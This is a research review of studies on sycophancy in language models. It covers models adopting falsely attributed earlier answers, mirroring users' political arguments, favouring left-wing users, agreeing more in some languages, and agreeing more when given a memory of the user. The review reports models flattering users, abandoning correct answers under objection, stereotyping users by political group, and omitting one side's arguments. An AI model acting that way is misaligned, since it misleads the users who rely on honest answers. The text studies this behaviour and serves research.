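In another experiment, Wang and Koch changed only who supposedly held the suggested position. They chose a position that the model had not favoured and presented it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often the model then favoured that position over its original one.

| Model | Model's own | User's | Another AI's |
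|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

No model adopted an answer attributed to the user more often than one attributed to the model itself. A user could therefore influence some models more by misreporting their earlier answers than by stating a view. The false report was worded "Note that your previous answer was", and in a follow-up with four models, most of the effect came from the word "your". Even after an argument for the original answer, seven of the models still favoured the planted one in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. Qwen 2.5 did so in 86% of such cases.

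An instruction easily swayed GPT-5.4, although it looks very independent in the table. When the prompt was "Consider position X when answering", the model favoured that position 85% of the time. It may have become better at ignoring false claims about its earlier answers without holding its moral views any more firmly.

Wang and Koch also had seven of the models discuss the dilemmas with three copies of themselves, which argued for assigned positions. When all three copies opposed GPT-4o, its probability of giving its original answer fell by 0.15. With one ally and two opponents, the probability rose by 0.27, compared with 0.13 when all three agreed. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.7 Max were also most confident with a single ally. Wang and Koch compare this to classic experiments in which people resisted a majority once one other person dissented. However, a model with one ally and two opponents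 is on one side of an even split, so it is not really outnumbered.

Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 instead lost confidence steadily as the number of opponents grew. They were the only two less capable models tested, so the results are weak evidence of how capability affects resistance in general.

### Arguments about where a belief came from

A model that resists social pressure may still yield to a bad argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth. They tested a group of models in October 2025 and their successors in February 2026. The newer models resisted social pressure better, such as the suggestion that friends should trust each other, but they still gave way to the argument that their beliefs merely reflect their training. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence came only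 from patterns in its training text, then applied this concession to the fact in question and withdrew its answer.

These conversations show that the argument can work, but not how often it would. Each model faced a long series of challenges, and the researchers counted it as yielding if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of five attempts. They also used only English and left out claims whose status varies between cultures.

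"You only think so because of Western data" is an argument of this form. A user might say this after a model advises a woman to keep her job against her family's wishes. The premise may well be true, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Someone who believes the Earth is round because a teacher said so is still right. A model trained mostly on text from another culture might give the opposite advice because of that text, and the objection would count equally against that advice. Sokol and colleagues make the related point that the stage of training in which a model acquired a belief does not settle how central the belief is to the model.

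The origin of a belief matters when it makes a mistake more likely. If the model had claimed that most families leave such decisions to the woman, the imbalance in its training text would be a good reason to doubt it, because the claim is about families everywhere and the text over-represents some of them. For moral advice, the imbalance suggests the model may have missed something, such as how much the woman would lose if she broke with her family. In a good reply, the model would look for such considerations and change its advice if they are strong enough.

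GPT-3.5's answer that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife came from its training, but a user who points this out has not given the model a reason to change that answer.

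## What happens when users argue about politics and contested values

A user who argues for one side of a political question usually persuades the model, and many models would also have agreed with a user who argued the opposite. Arguments seldom move a model away from the side the user is defending. A few models mostly keep their positions. In the largest test of whether models favour one political camp, they accepted left-wing arguments more often than right-wing ones, even when both led to the same conclusion.

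### Positions and mirrors

One conversation can't show whether a model has its own position or is copying the user's. If a model agrees with a user who argues for legal abortion, it might also support legal abortion when talking to an opponent, or it might agree with the opponent instead. Nogueira and colleagues, most of whom work for the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, therefore tested each model with three simulated users on every topic, one who supported a claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. Claude Opus 4.6 played all three in Brazilian Portuguese, following only a general plan.

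The 38 claims covered politics and social values (15), Brazil's economy (11), philosophy (6) and settled science (6). The researchers tested 13 models on every claim in five-turn conversations. The user supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided, and supporters and opponents stated their view at the start. In half of the conversations, the user kept asking for the model's opinion, more insistently each time. In the other half, the user never asked for an opinion. Supporters and opponents instead argued their side, with more facts and examples as the conversation went on, while undecided users explored both sides. Qwen3.5 then judged whether the model's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

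One of the claims was that the death penalty is justified. When users argued about it, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, held a fixed position, disagreeing with the claim whichever user it was talking to. Qwen3.5 mirrored the user, agreeing with the claim when talking to a supporter and disagreeing with it when talking to an opponent. Anyone who read only the opponent's two conversations would have thought both models opposed the death penalty. Qwen3.5 did oppose it when users asked for its opinion, but it didn't keep to that position when they argued.

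A model also counts as having a position if two of its three verdicts match and the third is neutral or a refusal. The remaining labels cover models that stay neutral throughout, refuse throughout, contradict both the supporter and the opponent, or show no clear pattern.

### Asking for an opinion and arguing

The median model mirrored the user on 50.0% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 78.9% when the user argued. The table shows eight of the 13 models, with figures as percentages of the 38 topics.

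| Model | Mirrors when asked | Mirrors in an argument | Has a position when asked | Has a position in an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.8 | 92.1 | 31.6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 21.1 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
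| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 60.5 |

According to the abstract, arguing makes sycophancy two to three times as common, but the medians imply a factor of only 1.6. The rate more than doubled for just two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even for these two, most of the increase came from topics on which they had shown no clear pattern when asked, rather than from positions they gave up.

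Mistral Large 3 mirrored users so often when they simply asked that arguing could raise its rate only a little. Opus 4.6 mirrored somewhat more when users argued, but had a position on just as many topics as when they simply asked. Kimi K2 was the only model that mirrored less when users argued. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest mirroring rate in both kinds of conversation despite being smaller than Opus, so a low rate doesn't require an especially large model.

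Same-sex marriage is one of the subjects on which models' survey answers look most typical of rich Western countries, but users can easily remove this default by arguing. When users asked for an opinion, seven of the nine large models supported same-sex marriage regardless, or nearly regardless, of who was asking. When users argued, five of those seven mirrored the user's position, and only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 kept their support.

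Repeatedly asking a model for its opinion has much of the same effect as arguing with it, but takes longer. Nogueira and colleagues had the judge score every turn in a sample of about 300 conversations. When users asked for an opinion, the models were on the user's side in 22% of first replies and 71% of fifth replies. When users argued, the figures were 41% and 78%. A model that never changed its position would still score 50% on this measure, because it would agree with one of the two partisan users, so the fifth-reply figures overstate the mirroring.

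### How far to trust the mirroring results

In the arguments, nobody had asked for the model's opinion, so the judge instead looked at whether the model conceded the user's points or pushed back. In one transcript, Opus told a supporter of legal abortion, "You've built a substantially strong argument." Such a remark can count towards agreement even if the model would give a more balanced answer when asked directly.

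The scientific topics make this a serious concern. Some models affirmed evolution when asked, but when users argued against it, the judge decided that these models had ended up rejecting it too and labeled them as mirroring. Either a few messages really did lead these models to reject evolution, which would be alarming, or the judge sometimes mistook polite concessions for rejection, which would mean that 78.9% is too high.

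Single results are also unreliable. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdicts matched only 79.1% of the time, and each topic's label depends on several verdicts. All four judge models agreed on 70.3% of a sample of 300. Errors like these partly cancel out across 38 topics, so the contrast between Llama and Haiku is reliable, but one model's label on one topic could easily change in a second run.

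Qwen3.5 judged its own conversations, Opus 4.6 argued with itself, and Maritaca AI makes two of the tested models, Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4. There is no sign that these overlaps made Qwen3.5 or Sabiá-4 look better, as each mirrored the user in 92.1% of arguments.

Mirroring also differs slightly from sycophancy. Each partisan user presented only one side's evidence, and a fair-minded listener who heard only that side might move toward it too. This defence works better for a person new to the subject than for a large language model, whose training data almost certainly included the standard arguments about the death penalty many times. If the model still sides with whichever arguments it was given last, something other than the evidence is probably deciding its answer.

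Newer models vary just as much. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much more strongly a model endorses a claim when the user seems to believe it. A score of zero means the user's belief makes no difference. In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each scored 7, Grok 4.6 scored 14, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. Scores were much higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question, with Fable 5 at 19 and GLM-5.2 at 70. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since a user who wants help writing something usually wants it to express their own view.

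### Left-wing and right-wing users

A model that gives way to both sides can still give way more readily to one of them, and labelling its behavior "mirroring" would hide that difference. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in three Qwen models and one Llama model.

The researchers began with 5,376 real debates from Debate.org, a website where two people argued over several rounds and readers voted for a winner. They gave each model one debater's messages, reworded where necessary to answer the model instead of the original opponent. A panel of other models then judged each reply. The researchers count a reply as adoption if it builds on the user's argument or accepts it without a meaningful reservation. A model can therefore adopt an argument without changing its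 stance on the question.

By the fifth turn, the models had adopted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing debaters, 15.5% of right-wing ones and 3.3% of those on the radical right. The effect of politics is smaller than these raw differences. Debaters chose their own topics and sides, and only 362 of the 7,075 conversations had five substantive turns. The gap between left and right was 7.6 percentage points after adjusting for the debater's side, apparent expertise and style, and for the distance between the model's initial stance and the debater's.

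The researchers then ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users, based on the Political Compass Test. In most of them, users of every political orientation defended both sides of every proposition. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. The arguments never mentioned the user's politics, so a model could infer the user's orientation only from the reasons the user gave.

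Repetition over five turns raised the rate at which models adopted progressive positions from 40.3% to 68.4%, and conservative positions from 7.3% to 26.7%. The user's reasoning also mattered. When users argued for the same position, models were 13.6 points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's, and 27.5 points more likely than a radical right-wing user's. Models were 5.5 points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a centrist's, and 8.2 points less likely to adopt a right-wing user's than a centrist's.

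The pattern also survived when both sides were present. The researchers showed the models real debates with both participants' messages and recorded which debater they preferred. They chose the left-wing debater in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing one in 33%. If models simply deferred to whoever was speaking, the presence of an opponent should have weakened this pattern. Nor were the models just picking the better debater by human standards, since they preferred the winner of the readers' vote only 56.9% of the time. (Readers have their own politics, of course, so their votes are an imperfect standard too.)

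### What the 13.6 points measure

Arguments for the same position may still differ in quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the arguments, and it may write better left-wing arguments for a conservative policy than right-wing arguments for a progressive one. Human annotators identified an argument's intended politics 92% of the time and its intended side 96% of the time, so the arguments were recognisable, but this doesn't show that they were equally good.

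The content of the arguments could also justify some of the difference. The radical-right profile calls for ethnonationalist, authoritarian and anti-egalitarian reasoning, which many developers deliberately train models to reject. A model that agrees with a policy but refuses to endorse an ethnic argument for it is arguably behaving well. This helps explain the 27.5-point gap much more than the 13.6-point one, because the ordinary right-wing profile relies on mainstream ideas such as property rights, family and personal responsibility.

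A check with 50 current policy questions gave slightly different results. Qwen3-32B adopted the arguments of left-wing users 35.0% of the time, compared with 19.0% for centrists and 19.2% for right-wing users. The advantage for left-wing users therefore seems fairly robust, but the separate penalty for right-wing users, which did not appear here, may depend on the questions.

These findings cover only Qwen and Llama models. The researchers could not afford to test proprietary models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini on the same scale. Grok would be especially interesting to study because it was the only model to fall on the right in the role-play test described earlier.

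### Training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

Elbouanani and colleagues also tested whether the preference for left-wing users depends on the text a model is trained on. They took 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with its Grok model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, did the same with Qwen3-32B, and repeated the simulated debates. The table shows how many points more likely each version was to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's.

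| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the gap in both models. According to the abstract, such training can "largely erase or reverse" the pattern, but a gap of −1.2 points is too close to zero to count as a reversal, even though the smaller model's unadjusted rates favoured right-wing users. Wikipedia training also narrowed the gap, so extra training on any encyclopedia's articles probably accounts for some of the change. The gaps after Wikipedia and Grokipedia training differed by 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one.

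Each copy was trained on only about 165 to 172 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with pretraining. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence, from the work on Chinese state media, that a modest amount of slanted text can change how a model handles politics. It doesn't show where the original preference came from, because training on text can erase a tendency equally well whether the model learned it from raters, example answers or other text.

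### Giving way to everyone, but not equally

A model can mirror its users and still favour one political side. Suppose it sides with progressive users on 90% of topics and with conservative users on 80%. It must side with both on at least 70% of topics, so it would rank as a heavy mirror, but it would still favour progressives by 10 percentage points. The model's default is then visible in how often each side gets it to agree and how many turns that takes.

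Over five turns of argument, the gap between the two sides widened in points but narrowed in relative terms. Adoption of progressive positions rose by 28 points, to 1.7 times its starting level, while adoption of conservative positions rose by 19 points, to 3.7 times its starting level. Changes of side are easier to interpret. When a model began on the opposite side from the user, left-wing users were 9.4 points more likely than right-wing users to convert it, again with the position held fixed.

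The overall rates are harder to reconcile. In the Brazilian test, the median model sided with both users on 79% of topics, whereas in the American-style debates models adopted only 27% of conservative arguments. Stricter scoring probably explains part of this. Elbouanani and colleagues do not count a reply that accepts the user's direction but adds a serious condition, while Nogueira and colleagues' judge could still count it as agreement. The persuader in the Brazilian test, Opus 4.6, is also much stronger than the Qwen and Llama models that played the users in the simulated debates. The questions, languages and tested models differed too, so neither percentage measures how often a typical chatbot gives way.

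### How much a better argument helps

If models respond to reasons, stronger arguments should move them further. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested four older models in English on the Political Compass Test and on 71 debating topics with arguments that people had rated for quality, and concluded that stronger arguments did move them further. The published text reports in detail that models moved in the direction of the argument, but it gives no correlation between an argument's quality and its effect.

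On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), Cohere's Command-R initially gave the propositions an average rating of −0.38. Its average rose to 0.67 after an argument in favour and fell to −1.09 after an argument against. DeepSeek-R1's average, by contrast, hardly moved after arguments in favour, though it fell from 0.39 to −0.53 after arguments against.

Arguing changed the models' answers on some propositions much more than on others. The models barely moved on whether one's own race has superior qualities, whether anyone can feel naturally homosexual, and whether discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. They easily changed their answers on punishment versus rehabilitation, charity versus social security, and national pride. Kaur suggests that safety training makes models rigid on certain subjects. This explanation fits the proposition about race, but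 less obviously the one about discipline.

Nogueira and colleagues provide better evidence on argument strength, because they varied who was arguing. When a model had been neutral with the undecided user, Opus 4.6 persuaded it in 83.6% of conversations and the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 in 77.3%. When the model had taken a side, Opus moved it from that position 71.0% of the time and Sabiazinho-4 58.6%. They infer that the quality of the argument matters mainly when there is an opinion to overcome. Opus's advantage over Sabiazinho-4 looks real when the model had taken a side, but the samples are too small to show that it is larger than when the model had been neutral.

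In the simulated debates, models adopted the arguments of expert users 51.2% of the time, those of ordinary informed citizens 50.2%, and those of users who wrote like casual social-media posters 41.2%. This suggests that poorly developed arguments do worse, but that citing political theory or research adds almost nothing to a competent one. Whether users argued emotionally, logically or through questions also made little difference.

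The model a user argues with matters far more than any of this. Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 gave up their positions only 6% to 27% of the time, no matter which of three models tried to persuade them.

### Saying who you are

A user can also influence a model by naming their political group. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from the effect of stating an opinion. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about American policy questions. Some prompts described the user's political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", some included a personal statement supporting one side, and some included both. Three judge models placed each reply on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

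When users gave only the description and no opinion, all 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the group. Models that reacted more to the group tended to react less to the opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Replies to right-wing and left-wing opinions differed by 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 but only 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. A test that used only opinions would therefore miss much of how some models adapt to their users.

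The user's political group sometimes influenced the models more than the opinion the user expressed. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved right by almost 7 points. This is a very direct form of stereotyping, and the user might never notice it.

Models move right for self-described conservatives but resist right-wing arguments. The two results involve different cues. Elbouanani and colleagues' users never named their politics, so the models could respond only to their reasons. A named group indicates what the user probably wants to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a similar finding by Törnberg and Schimmel that models' liberal bias shrank when the prompt identified the user as conservative. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that subtler cues can also have an effect, as politically loaded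 terms and premises changed the positions of ten models on topics from three countries.

Users' opinions also affected what replies left out, which a left-right score can miss. The judges found that 9% of replies left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user. This rose to 28% when the user stated an opinion and to 39% when the user also named a group. A reply can therefore leave users with less reason to question their view even if it doesn't endorse it.

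### How often models harden

Most studies of political argument can't detect entrenchment, because they record which side the model takes but not how firmly. A model that moves from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" is counted as unchanged. Wang and Koch's test on moral dilemmas is an exception. In that test, even arguments for positions far from the models' own moved their average answers slightly toward those positions.

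Models that move to the side opposite the user are easier for studies to detect, and they are rare. In Nogueira and colleagues' arguments, models contradicted both partisan users so rarely that the researchers grouped this behavior with staying neutral. The two labels together cover 12 of the 494 combinations of model and topic (2.4%), and eight of those 12 are from Haiku 4.5. A model that contradicts everyone may just be supplying the other side of the debate, without holding a firm view.

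*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found similarly few reversals. It gave five models a set of arguments for a viewpoint and checked whether models that started out favourable became neutral or negative. This happened in either 0% or 3.33% of cases, depending on the model and how the arguments were presented.

In a few results, the model moves in the opposite direction from the arguments it is given. In the preprint of her study, Kaur reports that Llama 3.2 became more favourable to the propositions when the prompt included arguments against them, with its average answer rising from −0.31 to 0.07. But when the arguments came after the model's first answer, as they would in a real disagreement, its average fell as expected.

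Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of a model moving away from its users' opinions. In Fu and colleagues' test, it leaned left when the user stated a right-wing opinion and right when the user stated a left-wing one, with a gap of 5.2 points between the two. Yet it moved strongly towards the user's opinion in many cases where the prompt also named the user's group. The model hadn't given an answer before the user stated an opinion, so it had no earlier answer to defend. It may have treated the user's statement as a second text to criticise, since the prompt asked for commentary on a news article and placed the statement below the article.

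Outside political argument, attempts to sway a model can often backfire. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added cues meant to influence a model's choice and found that only 0.2% backfired on everyday dilemmas. On a test of social stereotypes, however, 73% of the cues that had a clear effect on GPT-5.2 pushed it the opposite way when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. In most of these cases, the model named the cue and denied that it mattered. One plausible reason is that training against stereotypes makes a model overcorrect when it notices a cue about a social group. If so, arguments that sound prejudiced might sometimes backfire too, but the result for everyday dilemmas suggests that most arguments would not.

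Models can also seem to harden their positions when they are only playing a role. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to play supporters of different parties and gave them policy briefings. Balanced information tends to reduce hostility among real people, but it made these simulated partisans more hostile, and they moderated only when the briefings were irrelevant to politics. This reflects how GPT-5.1 portrays partisans more than its own views. In Khetan and Khetan's role-played scenarios, models committed themselves more strongly as the pressure grew, but their average political lean shifted by only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale. Grok moved most, shifting 8.4 points to the right. The pressure came from deadlines and conflicting loyalties, though, and nobody in the scenarios tried to argue Grok out of its position.

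## Objections in other languages and from other cultures, and whether a change lasts

Some models agree with users more readily in Hindi, Arabic or Khmer than in English. Much of this extra agreement seems to come from the tone of the prompt or from gaps in the models' knowledge, so it doesn't show that users outside the West get better answers when they object. A concession normally disappears when the conversation ends, unless the chatbot has a memory. In several models, however, a memory of the user also increases agreement in general.

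### The same beliefs in Hindi and English

Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, gave four small models 50 prompts in English and 50 matching ones in Hindi. In each, the user stated a belief or a plan, such as putting all their money into one company's shares, and asked about it. The model then chose between an answer that agreed and one that didn't. The models chose the agreeing answer for 0% to 8% of the English prompts and 16% to 22% of the Hindi ones. The difference was 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and tended to be largest for advice.

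The Hindi prompts were cultural adaptations, so the difference could come from the language or from the adaptation. To separate the two, Sattigeri also gave one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, literal Hindi translations. The model chose the agreeing answer for none of the English prompts, 2% of the literal translations and 16% of the adapted ones. Sattigeri attributes 2 percentage points of the gap to language and 14 to cultural adaptation. With 50 prompts, those differences amount to one prompt and seven prompts.

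The term "cultural adaptation" also overstates the changes to the prompts. Many of the English originals are already about India, including questions about its national sport and capital. In the published examples, the adaptation mostly changes the wording, such as replacing an everyday Hindi phrase for "I think" with a more formal "I believe". The result suggests that a more formal tone can make Qwen more agreeable, but it provides little evidence of how models respond to Indian values.

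Some of the scoring is doubtful too. In one example, the user thinks India has 28 states, which is correct, yet answering that it has only 28 counts as sycophantic. The figures for human agreement are exactly 100% minus each model's sycophancy rate, so they don't look like an independent check.

### Agreement in only one language

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) gave three models from 2024 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. They asked for each model's stance in six languages and counted how often it agreed with an opinion in exactly one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for 10% of the opinions, Gemini 1.5 Flash for 31% and GPT-4o mini for 33%. That language was usually Arabic for Claude and GPT-4o mini, and most often Chinese for Gemini.

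The prompts began "One of my friends thinks that", so the user never stated their own view, and a model that agreed with the friend was not clearly deferring to the user. From the full counts, the models also appear to have changed in different ways.

| Model and language | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 11 | 14 | 328 |
| Claude, Arabic | 73 | 96 | 184 |
| GPT-4o mini, English | 63 | 39 | 251 |
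| GPT-4o mini, Arabic | 160 | 0 | 193 |
| Gemini, English | 39 | 219 | 95 |
| Gemini, Arabic | 126 | 195 | 32 |

Claude agreed almost seven times as often in Arabic as in English, but it also disagreed almost seven times as often, so it seems to have taken sides more in Arabic without becoming more agreeable. GPT-4o mini never disagreed with an opinion in Arabic, even though the tweets included opposing views on the same subjects, which looks much more like a tendency to agree.

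The opinions that the models agreed with only in Arabic were mostly antifeminist or against abortion. Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that the models learned these leanings from Arabic text. If so, the models have a different default in Arabic, and a conservative user writing in Arabic might get agreement without having to object. But the models answered with their usual randomness, apparently only once per language, so some of the isolated agreements are probably due to chance.

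### Giving way without knowing the answer

A model may also give way because it doesn't know the answer in the user's language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) tested this with two sets of factual multiple-choice questions in six languages. After the model answered, the user objected without proposing another answer, for example by saying "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." The paper calls abandoning a right answer "true sycophancy" and abandoning a wrong one "uninformed deference." The ranges in the table cover the two sets of questions.

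| Model | Keeps a right answer | True sycophancy | Uninformed deference | Keeps a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18–24% | 23–32% | 41–42% | 8–11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37–41% | 23–28% | 24–27% | 9–11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60–61% | 17–19% | 14–15% | 6–8% |

Llama changed its answer in most conversations, but more often when it had been wrong than when it had been right. In 40% to 45% of cases of uninformed deference, the model switched to the right answer. A random switch away from a wrong answer on a four-option question would be right a third of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance.

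Models sometimes give in to users more in English than in other languages. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen abandoned 64% of its right answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, the language in which it answered the fewest questions correctly. In Sattigeri's test, a model from the same family agreed with users less in English than in Hindi. The two tests differ in whether the user speaks before or after the model answers, which might explain the different results.

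Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to translate the question into English and reason in English, which reduced true sycophancy by 16 to 34 points. That instruction could be a poor remedy for questions about family or religion. In the audit of personal advice, English prompts that named no country drew the most individualist answers, so reasoning in English might strengthen the default the user is disputing.

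Ignorance probably matters most in languages with very little training text. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, compared six models in 38 languages. In languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the models favoured an agreeing reply 11 to 36 points more often than in languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The increase was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones.

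Targeted training seems to help. Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian languages, agreed no more often in a group of lower-resource languages that includes Hindi and Tamil than in the best-resourced ones. But in languages like Khmer, it had the largest increase in agreement of all six models. Part of that increase may not be sycophancy. Shah and colleagues measured which of two prewritten replies each model assigned a higher probability, and a model that handles Khmer poorly might favor the agreeing reply because of an accident of wording.

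### When the user states a local custom

The closest evidence on cultural claims comes from *The Culture Within*, which also tested models on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. When the prompt named only the country, 58–75% of the models' written answers matched a published guide to local customs. Adding the real custom, that Indonesians don't open presents immediately, raised the share to 93–96%. Adding the false claim that they do open them immediately lowered it to 16–43%.

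Models follow a stated custom more often when the prompt names the country. When a real custom from outside the English-speaking countries went against a model's default, the models followed it 61% to 67% of the time without the country's name and 88% to 92% of the time with it. Models that followed a false custom often still had the correct information. When the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from using the part of the prompt that stated the false custom, the share of correct answers rose almost to its level without that custom.

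So a user who says "in Indonesia, we do it this way" will probably change the answer, whether or not the claim is true. This is useful when the user knows more than the model, since no guide can be right about every Indonesian family, but it is a problem when the user is repeating a stereotype. However, the custom was part of the first prompt, so these results don't show whether the models would change an answer they had already given.

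### A test of cultural objections

Searches of recent papers found no experiment in which users challenge a Western default on cultural grounds after the model has answered, although one may exist. Good survey results can't replace such an experiment. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that bringing a model closer to a country on the cultural map doesn't necessarily make it behave appropriately in a longer conversation.

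A suitable test could use advice. Suppose a woman in Lagos has a job offer abroad, her parents want her to stay, and she asks a model what to do. Judges score the advice from 0 (her family's wishes should decide) to 10 (her own wishes should decide). The researchers then continue copies of the conversation in three ways:

- **Local objection:** She says that families in Lagos count on the eldest child's income, so the advice makes leaving look easier than it is.
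- **Western objection:** She says that parents don't depend on their adult children's income, so the advice makes leaving look harder than it is. Many people in rich Western countries would assume this.
- **Neutral control:** She asks the model to go over its advice once more.

The two objections should be equally long and confident, and equally convincing to readers who know nothing about Lagos. Their positions should also be equally far from the first answer, because that distance affects how much models change their answers. In the table, the first answer scores 7, the local objection's position scores 4 and the Western objection's position scores 10. All the numbers are invented.

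| Invented model | First answer | After the control | After the local objection | After the Western objection | Same question in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Sycophantic | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Entrenched | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

The effect of an objection is the score after it minus the score after the control. The adapting model's score changes by −2.0 after the local objection but only +0.3 after the Western objection, since the Western objection fits Lagos badly. The sycophantic model follows the user in either direction, changing by −2.0 after the local objection and +2.0 after the Western one. The entrenched model changes by +0.9 after the local objection, away from what the user argued. A researcher who tried only the local objection could not tell the adapting model from the sycophantic one.

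A real model might instead move by −0.3 after the local objection and +2.0 after the Western one. It would then have a Western bias in how it handles objections, on top of any bias in its first answer.

The objections need to be about what families in Lagos expect, not what the woman herself values. If she said her career matters most to her, a model that ignored this because she lives in Nigeria would be stereotyping her. Researchers could also repeat the test without mentioning Lagos, much as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) compares conversations containing cultural details with neutral versions. If the local objection had the same effect without the city's name, the effect would not depend on the model's information about Lagos.

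The scores measure how far the advice moves, but not whether it improves. Counsellors in Lagos could judge that by comparing the original and revised advice without knowing which came first.

### Why a concession ends with the conversation

All three invented models return to 7.0 in a new conversation because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each reply, the chatbot's software gives the model the conversation so far, so an objection affects later replies in that conversation. A new conversation starts without the objection, and the same weights produce the same range of answers as before. A company may later train a new model on some users' conversations, but one person's objection would be a tiny part of the data.

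Memory features save notes about the user, such as "supports her parents and finds advice about family too Western", and add them to the prompt in later conversations. The model's weights stay the same, but its first answer can change. In the invented example, the adapting model might now start at 5.5 instead of 7.0. A short note can also keep the user's opinion but leave out the reason for it.

A long context window has a similar effect within a single conversation. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens at once, so an objection can stay in the prompt for weeks if the user stays in the same conversation.

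### Two weeks of history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American colleges each used GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks in one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

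Each model answered with no history, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile, a summary of facts about the student drawn from that history. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
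| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

For three of the models, a summary of the history raised agreement far more than the history itself. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the summary also told the model to personalise its reply. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Some of the increase with a full history may therefore come from the extra text alone. Llama's results are less reliable because it produced nonsense with 38% of the full histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

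By contrast, the students rated political explanations as closer to their own views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and even then by just a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

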